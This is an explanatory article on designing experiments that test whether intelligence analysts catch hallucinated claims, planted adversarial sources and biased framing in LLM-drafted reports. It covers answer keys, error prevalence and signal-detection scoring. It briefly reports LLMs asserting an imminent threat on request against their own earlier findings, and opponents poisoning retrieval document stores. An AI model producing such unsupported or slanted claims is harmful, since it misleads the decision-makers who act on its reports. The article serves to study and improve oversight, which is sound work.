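# Testing whether analysts catch errors in AI-assisted intelligence reports: hallucinated claims, adversarial content and biased framing

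## What is being tested, and why a reviewer's presence is not evidence

Intelligence analysts turn collected information into written judgements for people who must act on them, such as ministers, military commanders or a company's security staff. Much of their material is open-source intelligence (OSINT), drawn from publicly or commercially available information such as news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Analysts in a related field, cyber threat intelligence (CTI), report on attackers, their tools and their methods to the people who defend against them. Analysts in both fields increasingly begin with a draft from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to write, summarise and answer questions. LLMs make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person reviews the draft and can reject or correct it before anyone uses it.

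The experiments in this field test whether a reviewer notices when a draft is wrong. Very few have tested working analysts, so much of the evidence comes from other professions and other kinds of text.

### From collected sources to a finished report

To produce an AI-assisted intelligence report, analysts or automated tools first collect documents, posts and images. An LLM then reads some of this material and writes a summary, an answer or a whole report. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common arrangement, software searches a store of documents and passes the matching passages to the LLM, which can cite them. An analyst reviews the LLM's output, compares it with the sources as far as time allows, and edits it. The finished report goes to a reader who will probably never open the sources.

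In April 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He also said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. But the planned tasks listed in The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* include verifying findings as well as drafting assessments, so an analyst may end up checking one piece of AI output with the help of another. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said it could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists, as DiMolfetta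 (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*.

### One draft, three kinds of error

Here is an invented case. An analyst has three sources on the fictional port of Velm. A notice from the port authority announces that the container terminal will close from 3 to 9 May for dredging. A social media user who describes himself as a dock worker writes that armoured vehicles came off a ship on the night of 2 May. A satellite company reports on an image from 4 May: it shows no military vehicles, though cloud hid about a third of the port. From these the LLM writes:

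> The port of Velm is very likely moving to military use. Its container terminal closed on 3 May, and the port authority has announced a second closure in June (port notice). A social media user who describes himself as a dock worker reported that armoured vehicles came off a ship on the night of 2 May (social media post). Satellite imagery from 4 May does not rule out a military presence (satellite note).

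The June closure is a hallucinated claim, meaning an unintended statement by the LLM that its sources do not support. It would still be one if the port did close again in June, because nothing in the sources backs it. The analyst can catch it by opening the port notice and looking for June. This check is quick when the cited document is short, but takes longer when the document runs to eighty pages or when the claim combines several sources and no single one contains it.

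Now suppose a hostile intelligence service wrote the dock worker's post to draw attention away from another port. The post is then adversarial content, meaning false material that an opponent made to be taken as genuine, whether it reaches the analyst directly or through the LLM. Comparing the draft with the post would not reveal the falsehood, because the LLM reported the post accurately. The analyst has to look outside the draft and its citations, for example at the account's history, at what an independent witness says, or at who gains if the story spreads.

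Tying an LLM's output to retrieved documents is one of the main technical remedies for hallucination. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74 studies in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* and concluded that this remedy reduces accidental error but can amplify deliberate error once an opponent has got into the document store. They found no system designed to handle both problems together. Some source material is also contaminated before any LLM reads it. One study in their survey classed about 9% of 1.96 million tweets from professional OSINT communities as misinformation. That figure includes honest mistakes as well as planted stories, so it is weak evidence of how often opponents plant them.

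The draft would still mislead without the June closure and the planted post. The terminal did close on 3 May, but the draft leaves out the dredging. The satellite image does not rule out a military presence, but the company saw no military vehicles in the visible two thirds of the port. The opening sentence calls a conclusion "very likely" when the remaining evidence has little bearing on it. This is biased framing, in which selection, order, wording or stated confidence pushes the reader to a conclusion although each claim may be true. Because there is no false factual sentence to strike out, the analyst has to find the problem by rereading the sources and asking what a fair summary would have included.

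Citation checks, whether done by a person or a program, therefore barely test framing. Palmieri and colleagues point out that one system's reported citation accuracy of 96% applies to individual claims and does not show that the analysis frames them fairly.

There is also no agreed standard for judging whether framing is biased. The CIA (2026) announced in February that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products for failing tradecraft standards and for not being independent of political consideration. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds of finished intelligence reports issued over the past decade, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed. The original reviewers may have missed a slant, or the later reviewers, who answer to a different political leadership, may define slant differently. The announcement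 is the agency's own account, so it is not enough to establish which explanation is right. Anyone scoring analysts on framing will face the same difficulty.

The three types of error require different checks, so a reviewer may be good at catching one type and unable to catch another. A single score for "errors caught" would hide this difference.

### Why an approval proves little

When an analyst approves a draft, either it had no serious errors or the analyst missed some, and the approval does not show which. Counting corrections does not resolve this, because an analyst who fixes five errors may have found all of them or a tenth of them, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many the draft contained. An organisation can therefore log every review, with names and times, and still not know what share of errors its reviewers catch.

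Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output with too little checking, is also a reason to suspect that the share is lower than managers would like. People in the intelligence profession worry that analysts give AI-generated assessments more weight than the evidence deserves because they sound authoritative, and that this gets worse under time pressure or a heavy workload. An LLM can explain something false as coherently and confidently as something true, and readers ordinarily treat coherence as a sign that a writer understands the subject. A draft can also influence the analyst before the review stage, by settling what the question is and which explanations are worth considering. She then judges the draft's reasoning instead of building her own. These effects are plausible, but the argument for them includes no measurement of how often they occur.

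To get a figure, researchers need an experiment in which they know where the errors are, and usually a comparison. In a randomised comparison, chance decides which participants work under which condition, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. The control group works without the thing being tested. For example, to find out whether LLM drafts lead analysts astray, researchers could give half of them the sources on Velm and the draft, and the other half (the control group) only the sources, then count how many reports from each group predict a June closure. The result comes with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true figure. The usual 95% method produces a range that contains the true figure in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study.

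Both groups in this example could fall for the dock worker's post, since both would read it. The difference between the groups measures the errors the LLM adds, but not how many the analyst would have made anyway, so researchers need to report the raw counts as well.

### The official yardstick

To count errors, researchers first need a standard for what a good report looks like. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets the official standard in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine "tradecraft standards" on matters such as sourcing, uncertainty and argument.

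Several of these correspond closely to the errors in the Velm draft. Analysts should identify the sources behind a judgement and describe what affects their credibility. The directive lists "possible denial and deception" among these factors, which covers the planted post. Analysts should also separate what the sources report from their own assumptions and judgements. They should weigh plausible alternative explanations (dredging, in this case) and acknowledge significant contrary information, such as an image showing no military vehicles.

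The directive is most exact about probability, tying seven standard phrases to numerical ranges, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "roughly even chance" (45–55%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). "Very likely" means 80–95%, so the opening sentence of the Velm draft makes a numerical claim, and a reviewer can ask whether a closure for dredging, one anonymous post and a partly clouded image justify it. Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the basis for a judgement is. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The directive does not define "high confidence", so a researcher scoring overstated confidence would have to supply a definition.

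Other rules make sources traceable. Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to take their descriptions of intelligence and diplomatic sources from the source documents and to explain any substantial change. In December 2024 ODNI issued a further standard on citing open-source and commercial data, which Federal News Network reported also covers services that run on AI. These rules help a reviewer catch hallucinated claims, because the reviewer can trace claims to their sources, but they help much less when the analyst has correctly cited a planted source.

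According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, the office already evaluates hundreds of finished products from across the intelligence agencies against the standards, and the agencies run their own evaluations too. Because these programmes grade finished reports, a good grade does not show whether the reviewer removed ten errors or the draft never contained any. An evaluator can also miss a planted source for the same reasons the analyst did. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing describe applying the standards to LLM text as an open research question, and note that an LLM may give different outputs for identical inputs and may invent its sources.

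### What the research has left out

The July 2026 survey by Palmieri and colleagues is the most direct attempt so far to find out whether anyone has tested analysts' oversight of LLMs in OSINT and CTI. They sorted studies by the stage of intelligence work that each mainly addressed. Fourteen dealt with collection, twelve with analysis and four with human review. By their count, researchers had proposed some form of oversight in five of nine areas of application, and had fully evaluated it in none. They found no tests of whether oversight works in the papers on agentic systems, in which the LLM plans its own steps and operates search tools. In one of those papers, Mukhopadhyay and Luther set out checkpoints at which a person must confirm or override the system before it continues. Palmieri and colleagues consider this the most principled design of its kind, but Mukhopadhyay and Luther did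 not evaluate whether analysts catch the system's errors at the checkpoints.

Even the most realistic evaluation in the survey, CyberThreat-Eval, tested LLMs rather than the analysts who judged their work. Chen and colleagues had LLMs sort 488 threat articles, search 55 web addresses in depth and draft reports, which analysts then judged. No model wrote acceptable reports on complex questions of who was behind an attack, though the models were of the GPT-4 generation and newer ones may well do better. The study used the analysts' judgement as the measure of quality, so it could not show how often that judgement fails.

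The number of errors reviewers face is also unknown. More than twenty of the surveyed studies name hallucination as a concern, but only one measured its rate in a complete OSINT system. That study, Allam's bachelor's thesis on a system built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found a rate of 4%. The documents it used were carefully chosen and are private, so other researchers cannot repeat the test on them.

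The survey has weaknesses, most of which its authors state. They chose the 74 studies by expert judgement, not through a repeatable search, and one person screened and coded them, with no second reader to measure agreement. They did not search several major indexes exhaustively. The total of 74 also overstates the evidence, because it includes 14 papers on unrelated subjects such as quantum computing and surgery, and only 48 of the 74 went through full data extraction. The finding that "none of the agentic papers" did so rests on just four papers, one of them by the survey's own lead author. Another team might have found a relevant experiment that this one missed, though it would be surprising if they had missed a large literature.

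Palmieri and colleagues recommend that LLMs help with collection and first-pass analysis while analysts review the results, and they call this the most defensible arrangement on present evidence. But they also cite an experiment in which ten professional threat hunters judged fake threat reports genuine about as often as real ones, which they take to suggest that review does not work against adversarial content. They concede that their recommendation is an inference and that nobody has tested it directly. It may still be right, since removing the analyst would remove whatever protection she provides, but nobody knows how much protection that is.

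In their research agenda, Palmieri and colleagues therefore call for studies that measure whether analysts identify hallucinated claims, adversarially generated content and biased framing in LLM-assisted OSINT output, rather than merely record that a system includes a reviewer. They also want researchers to establish how familiar with LLMs an analyst must be for her review to be of much use, and how accuracy and working time change as the system acts more on its own. They set a minimum of 30 participants for the error-detection studies and treat that number as conventional, but they do not calculate what size of effect 30 people could reveal.

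## Building test reports whose errors are known

The studies that Palmieri and colleagues call for need test reports in which the researchers already know which claims are wrong. Some choices in building these reports, such as how many errors to include, can change how many errors reviewers catch.

### From sources to an answer key

The researchers first choose the sources and save a fixed copy of each. Real sources make the task realistic, but an analyst who remembers the events can spot an error without checking the sources. Invented sources avoid this. For *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues made up a group called the CtrlZ Society and gave eight LLMs its social media posts, a blog post, a news article, a domain registration record and other traces. Because they had written every source, they could tell when a model went beyond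 the material. They rated the models' work on scales such as high, medium or low, so the study gives no error rate.

An LLM then writes the report. The researchers record the model's version and instructions and give every participant the same text.

Next they split the report into single claims, each of which can be right or wrong on its own. The second sentence of the Velm draft contains two claims, that the terminal closed on 3 May and that the port authority has announced another closure in June. If the sentence were left whole and only one claim was right, the experts would have to give both the same label, and nobody could tell which one a reviewer objected to.

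Two or more experts now label every claim against the sources without seeing each other's labels. They need to judge both whether the sources support the claim and whether it is true, because the answers differ when a claim relies on a planted source like the dock worker's post. Even simple claims cause disagreement. The port notice announces that the terminal will close on 3 May, while the draft states that it closed. One expert may accept this, and another may object that no source confirms that the terminal did close.

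The researchers then measure how far the experts agree. The plain percentage is misleading when most claims are sound. Suppose two experts label 100 claims. Both call 85 supported, both call 5 unsupported, and each marks as unsupported another 5 that the other accepts. They agree on 90%. But each of them calls 90% of the claims supported, so if they had handed out their labels at random they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

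κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each expert had called half of the claims unsupported, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. The low kappa in the first case reflects a real problem. Of the 15 claims that at least one expert called unsupported, both experts called only 5 unsupported, so their judgments are a weak basis for scoring anyone else.

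The experts discuss each dispute, and a third expert decides where they still disagree. They write down the rule behind each decision (for example, that an announced closure does not count as a completed one) and apply it to the whole report. Researchers should drop any claim that stays contested and publish the kappa from before the discussion, since the later figure will be higher.

Researchers finalize the answer key before the first participant starts. Otherwise they could turn a participant's false alarm into a correct answer, or the reverse, after seeing the results. Participants sometimes find a real error that the experts missed, and the researchers can then report a corrected score next to the original one.

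### An example from real work

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses material from the daily work of a cyber threat intelligence team at a large technology company. Experts set the correct priority scores for the 488 articles that the LLMs sorted. For the drafting stage, they chose 412 articles from which the LLMs had to explain who was behind an attack and how it happened. The answer key also contains 1,310 indicators of compromise (technical traces of an attack, such as IP addresses and file hashes) and 1,565 labels for attackers' techniques. The indicators were easy to identify, but the techniques required expert judgement.

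GPT-4o graded the written explanations using criteria that the team had drafted with senior security experts. Chen and colleagues report over 95% agreement between GPT-4o and the experts on about 100 articles. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the experts reviewed GPT-4o's verdicts instead of labelling the articles independently, and seeing the verdicts first invites automation bias. The team also revised GPT-4o's instructions over two rounds in response to the experts' comments, and the figure is not corrected for chance agreement.

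An expert's own reading is not a reliable answer key either. In one episode, the team's drafting system reported that many MikroTik devices had shipped with a built-in administrator account and a blank password, which attackers exploited. The expert reviewing the case had missed this despite reading several articles. An expert labelling the claim from memory might have called it unsupported, so labellers need to check every claim against the sources.

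The benchmark would make good raw material for a test of reviewers, but its key covers only what a good report should contain. A reviewer study would also need new labels showing whether each sentence in a particular draft has support.

### Six types of error

The answer key should also record what kind of error each one is. This is a working list, with examples from the Velm case:

| Type | Example | How a reviewer could catch it |
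|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The draft cites a customs bulletin that does not exist | Look for the bulletin |
| Real source that does not contain the claim | The draft cites the port notice for a June closure | Read the notice |
| Wrong person or date | The terminal closes from 3 to 19 May | Compare the dates with the notice |
| Wrong relation | The terminal closed because armoured vehicles had arrived | Check whether any source connects the two |
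| Unsupported inference | The ship belonged to the navy | Ask what the conclusion rests on |
| Misstated confidence | The port is "very likely" moving to military use | Weigh all the evidence together |

Software can find some of these easily. *GhostCite* (2026) extracted 331,809 citations from LLM outputs, and an automatic check classed 50.29% of them as invalid. A manual check of 400 valid and 400 invalid citations found 8 classification mistakes, all among those classed as invalid. But this kind of automatic check only establishes that a cited work exists, so the reader still has to find out whether it supports the claim. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), a study of LLM-written rules for detecting network intrusions, similarly treats non-existent IP addresses and unrelated vulnerability numbers as easy to spot and leaves subtler errors to human evaluation.

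A quick check of the source can miss some errors. In one case from Chen and colleagues, an LLM mislabeled a commit ID, which identifies a version of software code, as the hash of a malicious file. The string was in the article, so a reviewer who searched for it would have found it. Unsupported inferences can be even harder to catch, because they often start from something true. Many of the models that Baloyi and colleagues tested suggested that the CtrlZ Society might be in Iceland, because it had registered its web domain through a company based there.

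Some errors are also harder to detect than others of the same type. *A Phish Scale*, by Steves, Greene and Theofanos, rates how hard a phishing message is for people to detect. A comparable scale for errors in reports would help show whether one group of reviewers did better than another or merely had easier errors to find.

A list of claims doesn't include what the draft left out, such as the dredging at Velm, so tests of framing need paired reports that present the same facts differently.

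### Planting errors or keeping the model's own

A seeded error is one that researchers put into the test material. They know where it is, choose its type and difficulty, and have the correct version to compare it with. But it may look artificial. If they change a date in one sentence and forget to update a later sentence that depends on it, reviewers can catch the contradiction without opening a source.

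Researchers may also seed errors in the wrong places. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who use LLMs, argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. The same should hold for analysts. An ambiguous sentence in a source may mislead the LLM and the reviewer in the same way. Researchers who seed errors in clear passages will miss this overlap and may overestimate how much protection the reviewer provides.

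Errors that the LLM made on its own preserve the overlap, but finding them takes a lot of work, because experts have to label the whole report. They are also unevenly distributed. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, between 12% and 31% of the indicators that the models extracted were wrong, depending on the model, compared with 65% to 82% of the attack techniques. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested five LLMs on finding IP addresses in deliberately disguised code, and one address, 192.168.17.101, accounted for over 95% of the false ones. A reviewer could score well on such errors just by learning to distrust that address.

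As a compromise, researchers can collect natural errors from many drafts and select a balanced set. They can also ask an LLM to write the error. When Baloyi and colleagues asked for a summary asserting that the CtrlZ Society was a credible and imminent threat, several models wrote one, although they had earlier found no such threat. Errors produced this way are in an LLM's usual style, but may not be the ones it would make unprompted.

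Errors from an older model may not resemble those of a current one. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) includes an example in which Falcon-7B, a small early model, accepts that Barack Obama was crowned Miss Teen USA in 1997. In another example, GPT-4o-mini correctly rejects a false claim about precipitation but attributes the correction to *Science* magazine and the World Health Organization without any basis. Almost anyone would catch the first error, but catching the second requires looking up the sources. Two examples do not establish a trend, but they show how a test built on old drafts could reward reviewers for catching mistakes they no longer see. Most of the OSINT and CTI material, including *CyberThreat-Eval*, has this problem. Researchers should draft their reports with the system the analysts use, and date the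 results.

### How many errors to include

Prevalence is the share of items in the material that are errors. Nobody has a good estimate of the share that analysts meet at work, which would be the obvious one to use. Palmieri and colleagues describe the 4% from Allam's thesis, *The impact of artificial intelligence on OSINT technologies* (2025), as a floor reached under favourable conditions. Allam's system also failed to complete 11% of its tasks. Its factual accuracy was 92%, which suggests that the 4% does not cover every factual mistake.

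Newer measurements do not replace it, because they cover other tasks and count different things. In the study of disguised code, the models invented an address in 0% to 4.8% of queries. *BEACON* (2025), on cybercrime analysis, counted each wrong label as a hallucination and found that further training cut the rate from 36% to 14% of the labels assigned. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted whole runs of LLM agents attempting cybersecurity tasks, and found hallucinations in 47.8% of the successful runs and 94.7% of the failed ones.

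An error rate per claim is very different from an error rate per report. If 4% of claims are wrong, a report with 25 claims contains one error on average. If errors were independent, 64% of such reports would contain at least one. In practice they seem to cluster. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 400 real conversations with two answers each and found hallucinations in 31.4% of the answers. If these were independent, about 53% of the conversations would have contained at least one, but only 41% did. A realistic set of test reports would therefore include some with several errors and many with none.

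Prevalence matters because people tend to miss rare things. The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in a bag X-ray. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's willingness to report one fell by a large margin, 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices, so expertise may not protect analysts either. The true effect is probably smaller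 than 1.8, because the smaller studies reported the most extreme results, which can happen when weaker results go unpublished.

The effect may not carry over to reading reports. It was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and analysts rarely get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments with the opposite result, in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rare, they began to count more borderline items as belonging to it. Deciding whether a claim has enough support resembles this sorting task at least as much as it resembles looking for a weapon, so reviewers who see few errors might start to object to sound claims.

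The closest evidence on written material comes from email. According to the security company Kaspersky, Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested 33 students with malicious emails at rates of 1%, 5% or 20%, and found that the rarer the emails were, the harder they were to spot. The sample was small, and the students were not analysts and judged whole messages rather than claims inside a report.

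At an error prevalence of 4%, a reviewer who checks four reports of 25 claims meets about four errors, and missing one lowers the score from 100% to 75%. Raising the prevalence gives more errors to score but may put reviewers on guard. Phishing experiments often accept that risk. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* used 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones. A test with such an even split probably overstates the share of errors the same people would catch at 4%. Researchers who can recruit enough reviewers could give some of them reports with few errors and others reports with many, to measure how much prevalence affects detection. They should not tell participants after each claim whether they were right, unless reviewers get such feedback at work.

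### Whether to warn the reviewers

Whether to tell participants that the reports contain errors is a similar dilemma. If they aren't warned, some may think their task is to polish the prose, and their failure to flag a false claim will be weak evidence that they couldn't have caught it. But a warning may lead them to hunt for errors in a way they never would in their ordinary work.

A warning can also lead people to catch more errors just by making them more suspicious of everything. In a mammogram-reading experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, Kunar and colleagues gave participants feedback that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed. The participants then became too ready to report cancer. Researchers therefore have to count objections to sound claims as well as errors caught.

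More detailed warnings do not necessarily help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes a 2023 attempt to teach people where an LLM tends to fail. The teaching did not make them more accurate when they worked with the LLM. This result needs careful interpretation because, as the paper notes, someone may correctly decide not to rely on the LLM and still be unable to solve the problem alone.

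A sensible default is to tell participants roughly what analysts already know. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people made judgements with help from an AI that was known to be usually, but not always, right. Telling participants this about the AI is honest and doesn't reveal how many errors there are or that the researchers planted some. Researchers who want to measure the effect of a warning can randomly assign some participants to receive a stronger one.

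Researchers still have to justify concealing the planted errors to an ethics committee, by showing that the study would not work without the concealment and that the risk to participants is small. The main risk to analysts is that a low score could harm their careers, so employers should not see individual results. Afterwards the researchers explain what they concealed and why, show participants the errors, and let them withdraw their data. Without this debriefing, a participant might remember a planted falsehood as fact and repeat it in real work. If colleagues take part on different days, the researchers may have to delay the full explanation until everyone has finished, and should tell participants this at the start.

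### Sharing out the reports

Suppose researchers want to know whether links to the relevant source passages help reviewers. Each participant checks two reports, one on Velm and one on the fictional airfield of Tarn. If everyone did Velm without links and then Tarn with them, a better result on Tarn could come from the links, from practice, or from Tarn being easier. Counterbalancing deals with this by varying the order and the pairing across groups of equal size:

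| Group | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Velm with links | Tarn without links |
| 2 | Velm without links | Tarn with links |
| 3 | Tarn with links | Velm without links |
| 4 | Tarn without links | Velm with links |

Each report now appears equally often with and without links, and equally often first and second, so a difference in difficulty between the reports no longer favours either condition.

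Researchers can do the same with the errors. One version of the Velm report gives the wrong closing date but describes the satellite image correctly, and the other gives the right date but misdescribes the image. Half of the participants read each version. Each claim is then wrong for some participants and right for others, so the researchers can see whether people object to it because it is wrong or because it looks suspicious. This is easiest with seeded errors, since the correct version already exists.

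The first report can affect how people read the second, even with counterbalancing. A reviewer who uses a link to discover an invented source in the first report may distrust everything in the second, even if it has no links. This would make the links look less useful than they are. Researchers can check for this effect by comparing the groups on their first report only, or avoid it by giving each participant only one condition, which requires more participants.

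## Scoring what reviewers catch and what they wrongly reject

Researchers compare the claims each reviewer flagged as wrong with the answer key. The percentage of claims she judged correctly is a misleading score when errors are rare. If 4% of claims are false, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is 96% accurate. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) gives the medical example of a doctor who is right 99% of the time by never diagnosing a disease that 1% of people have.

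A reviewer who finds errors can score lower on accuracy than one who accepts every claim without reading it. Suppose a report has 50 claims, two of them false, and a reviewer flags 60% of false claims and 5% of sound ones. On average, she catches 1.2 false claims, misses 0.8 and wrongly flags 2.4 of the 48 sound claims. She therefore judges 46.8 of the 50 claims correctly, or 93.6%, while accepting every claim would score 96%.

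### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate, H, is the share of false claims that the reviewer flags, here 60%. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound claims that she flags, here 5%.

An experiment by Robson and colleagues shows how much the hit rate can leave out. They asked 44 trained fingerprint examiners and 44 novices whether pairs of similar-looking prints came from the same finger. The hit rate, the share of true matches recognised, was 77% for the examiners and 70% for the novices. These figures alone understate the examiners' advantage, because the novices also declared a match for 52% of the pairs that came from different fingers, compared with 12% for the examiners.

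People who act on the flags will want to know what share of them are correct. The reviewer in the example raises an average of 3.6 flags per report, of which only 1.2, or one in three, are correct. This share depends heavily on prevalence. If 25 of the 50 claims were false, the same reviewer would catch 15 of them and wrongly flag 1.25 sound claims, so 92% of her flags would be correct. An organisation can therefore learn almost nothing about flags on its ordinary reports from the share measured in a test with so many errors.

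### Better judgement or more suspicion

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's skill at recognising errors from her general tendency to flag things as errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for studying how well people oversee AI.

The theory assumes that every claim raises some amount of doubt in the reviewer's mind. False claims raise more doubt on average, but there is overlap, because some sound claims look odd and some false ones look ordinary. She flags a claim when her doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average doubt for false claims and the average doubt for sound ones. The criterion, c, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between these averages. Researchers calculate both from H and F:

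d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so Z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so Z(84%) is about 1. Shares under 50% give negative values. In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV. For the reviewer in the example, Z(60%) is about 0.25 and Z(5%) is about −1.64:

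d′ = 0.25 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.9

c = −½ (0.25 − 1.64) ≈ 0.7

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell false claims from sound ones. A positive c means she is reluctant to flag claims, and a negative c means she flags them readily. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two imaginary people taking a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the other has rates of 98% and 50%. Their accuracy is 84% and 74%, but both have a d′ of 2. They differ only in how readily they call a face old.

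The sign of c depends on what the researchers count as a hit, and studies differ. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) counts correctly labeling an image "AI-generated" as a hit, so a negative c again means flagging readily. Studies of fake news often count believing a true headline as a hit, so a "conservative" participant rejects many headlines, whereas a conservative reviewer in the example above flags very little.

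Now suppose that the organisation warns its reviewers about false claims, and that the warning lowers c from 0.7 to 0.2 without changing d′. Suppose also that another organisation gives its reviewers a tool that raises the hit rate by the same amount and leaves false alarms alone. For the same report of 50 claims, the averages are:

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | False claims caught | Sound claims flagged | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
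|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 33% | 93.6% |
| After the warning | 77% | 12.5% | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 20% | 87.1% |
| With the tool | 77% | 5% | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 39% | 94.3% |

Counting only the errors caught would make the warning and the tool look equally good. The warning produces between ten and eleven extra false alarms for each additional error caught. It may still be worthwhile if the error could lead to a military strike, but it is harder to justify if the error is a wrong date in a weekly digest.

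Early evaluations of *Bad News*, an online game that teaches people about misinformation by having them spread it, found that players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports that a later re-analysis found that, in all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of headlines in general without getting better at telling true from false. One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, which used different headlines before and after the game, so the later ones may have been easier to judge. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets of headlines between groups, and found no reliable change in either discrimination or suspicion. Some other recent experiments found small gains in discrimination.

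*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports the opposite pattern. Hurried participants became worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more or less inclined to believe headlines overall. Their accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 69.6%.

Warnings do not always make people more suspicious of accurate content. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a warning led participants to rate hallucinated answers as less accurate but did not affect their ratings of genuine ones. Even with the warning, they recognised only 32% of minor hallucinations and 57% of major ones. Unlike people judging a bare headline, analysts can open the sources, so a warning that prompts them to check more might also raise d′.

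### When equal accuracy hides missed errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the US public to check answers that an LLM had supposedly extracted from three articles on endangered animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an LLM's explanation, which usually defended the answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the group shown explanations caught far fewer of the wrong answers.

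The published averages allow a rough calculation of what happened. A participant is accurate when she rejects a wrong answer or accepts a right one, and her acceptance rate is the share of all answers that she accepts. With 30% of answers wrong:

accuracy = 0.3 × H + 0.7 × (1 − F)

acceptance = 0.3 × (1 − H) + 0.7 × (1 − F)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives H = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, and F follows from either line.

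| Material for checking | Accuracy | Acceptance | H (estimate) | F (estimate) | d′ (estimate) | c (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| LLM explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

People who read the LLM's explanation missed about 60% of the wrong answers but hardly ever rejected a right one, which nearly offset the misses in their accuracy score. Their d′ was close to that of the other groups, so the explanation seems mainly to have made them less willing to reject answers. These estimates come from group averages and assume that exactly 30% of each group's answers were wrong, so small differences in d′ mean nothing, but the difference in c is too large to dismiss for that reason.

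### What to record besides the flag

A reviewer can flag the right sentence for the wrong reason, for example because she doubts the May closure at Velm when the error is the June one. To avoid crediting this, researchers should ask her to mark the exact words she thinks are wrong and briefly explain the problem. Someone who does not know which condition she was in can then grade the explanation. The explanation should be compulsory, because Kamali and colleagues made theirs optional and received only 365 comments for 2,544 judgements.

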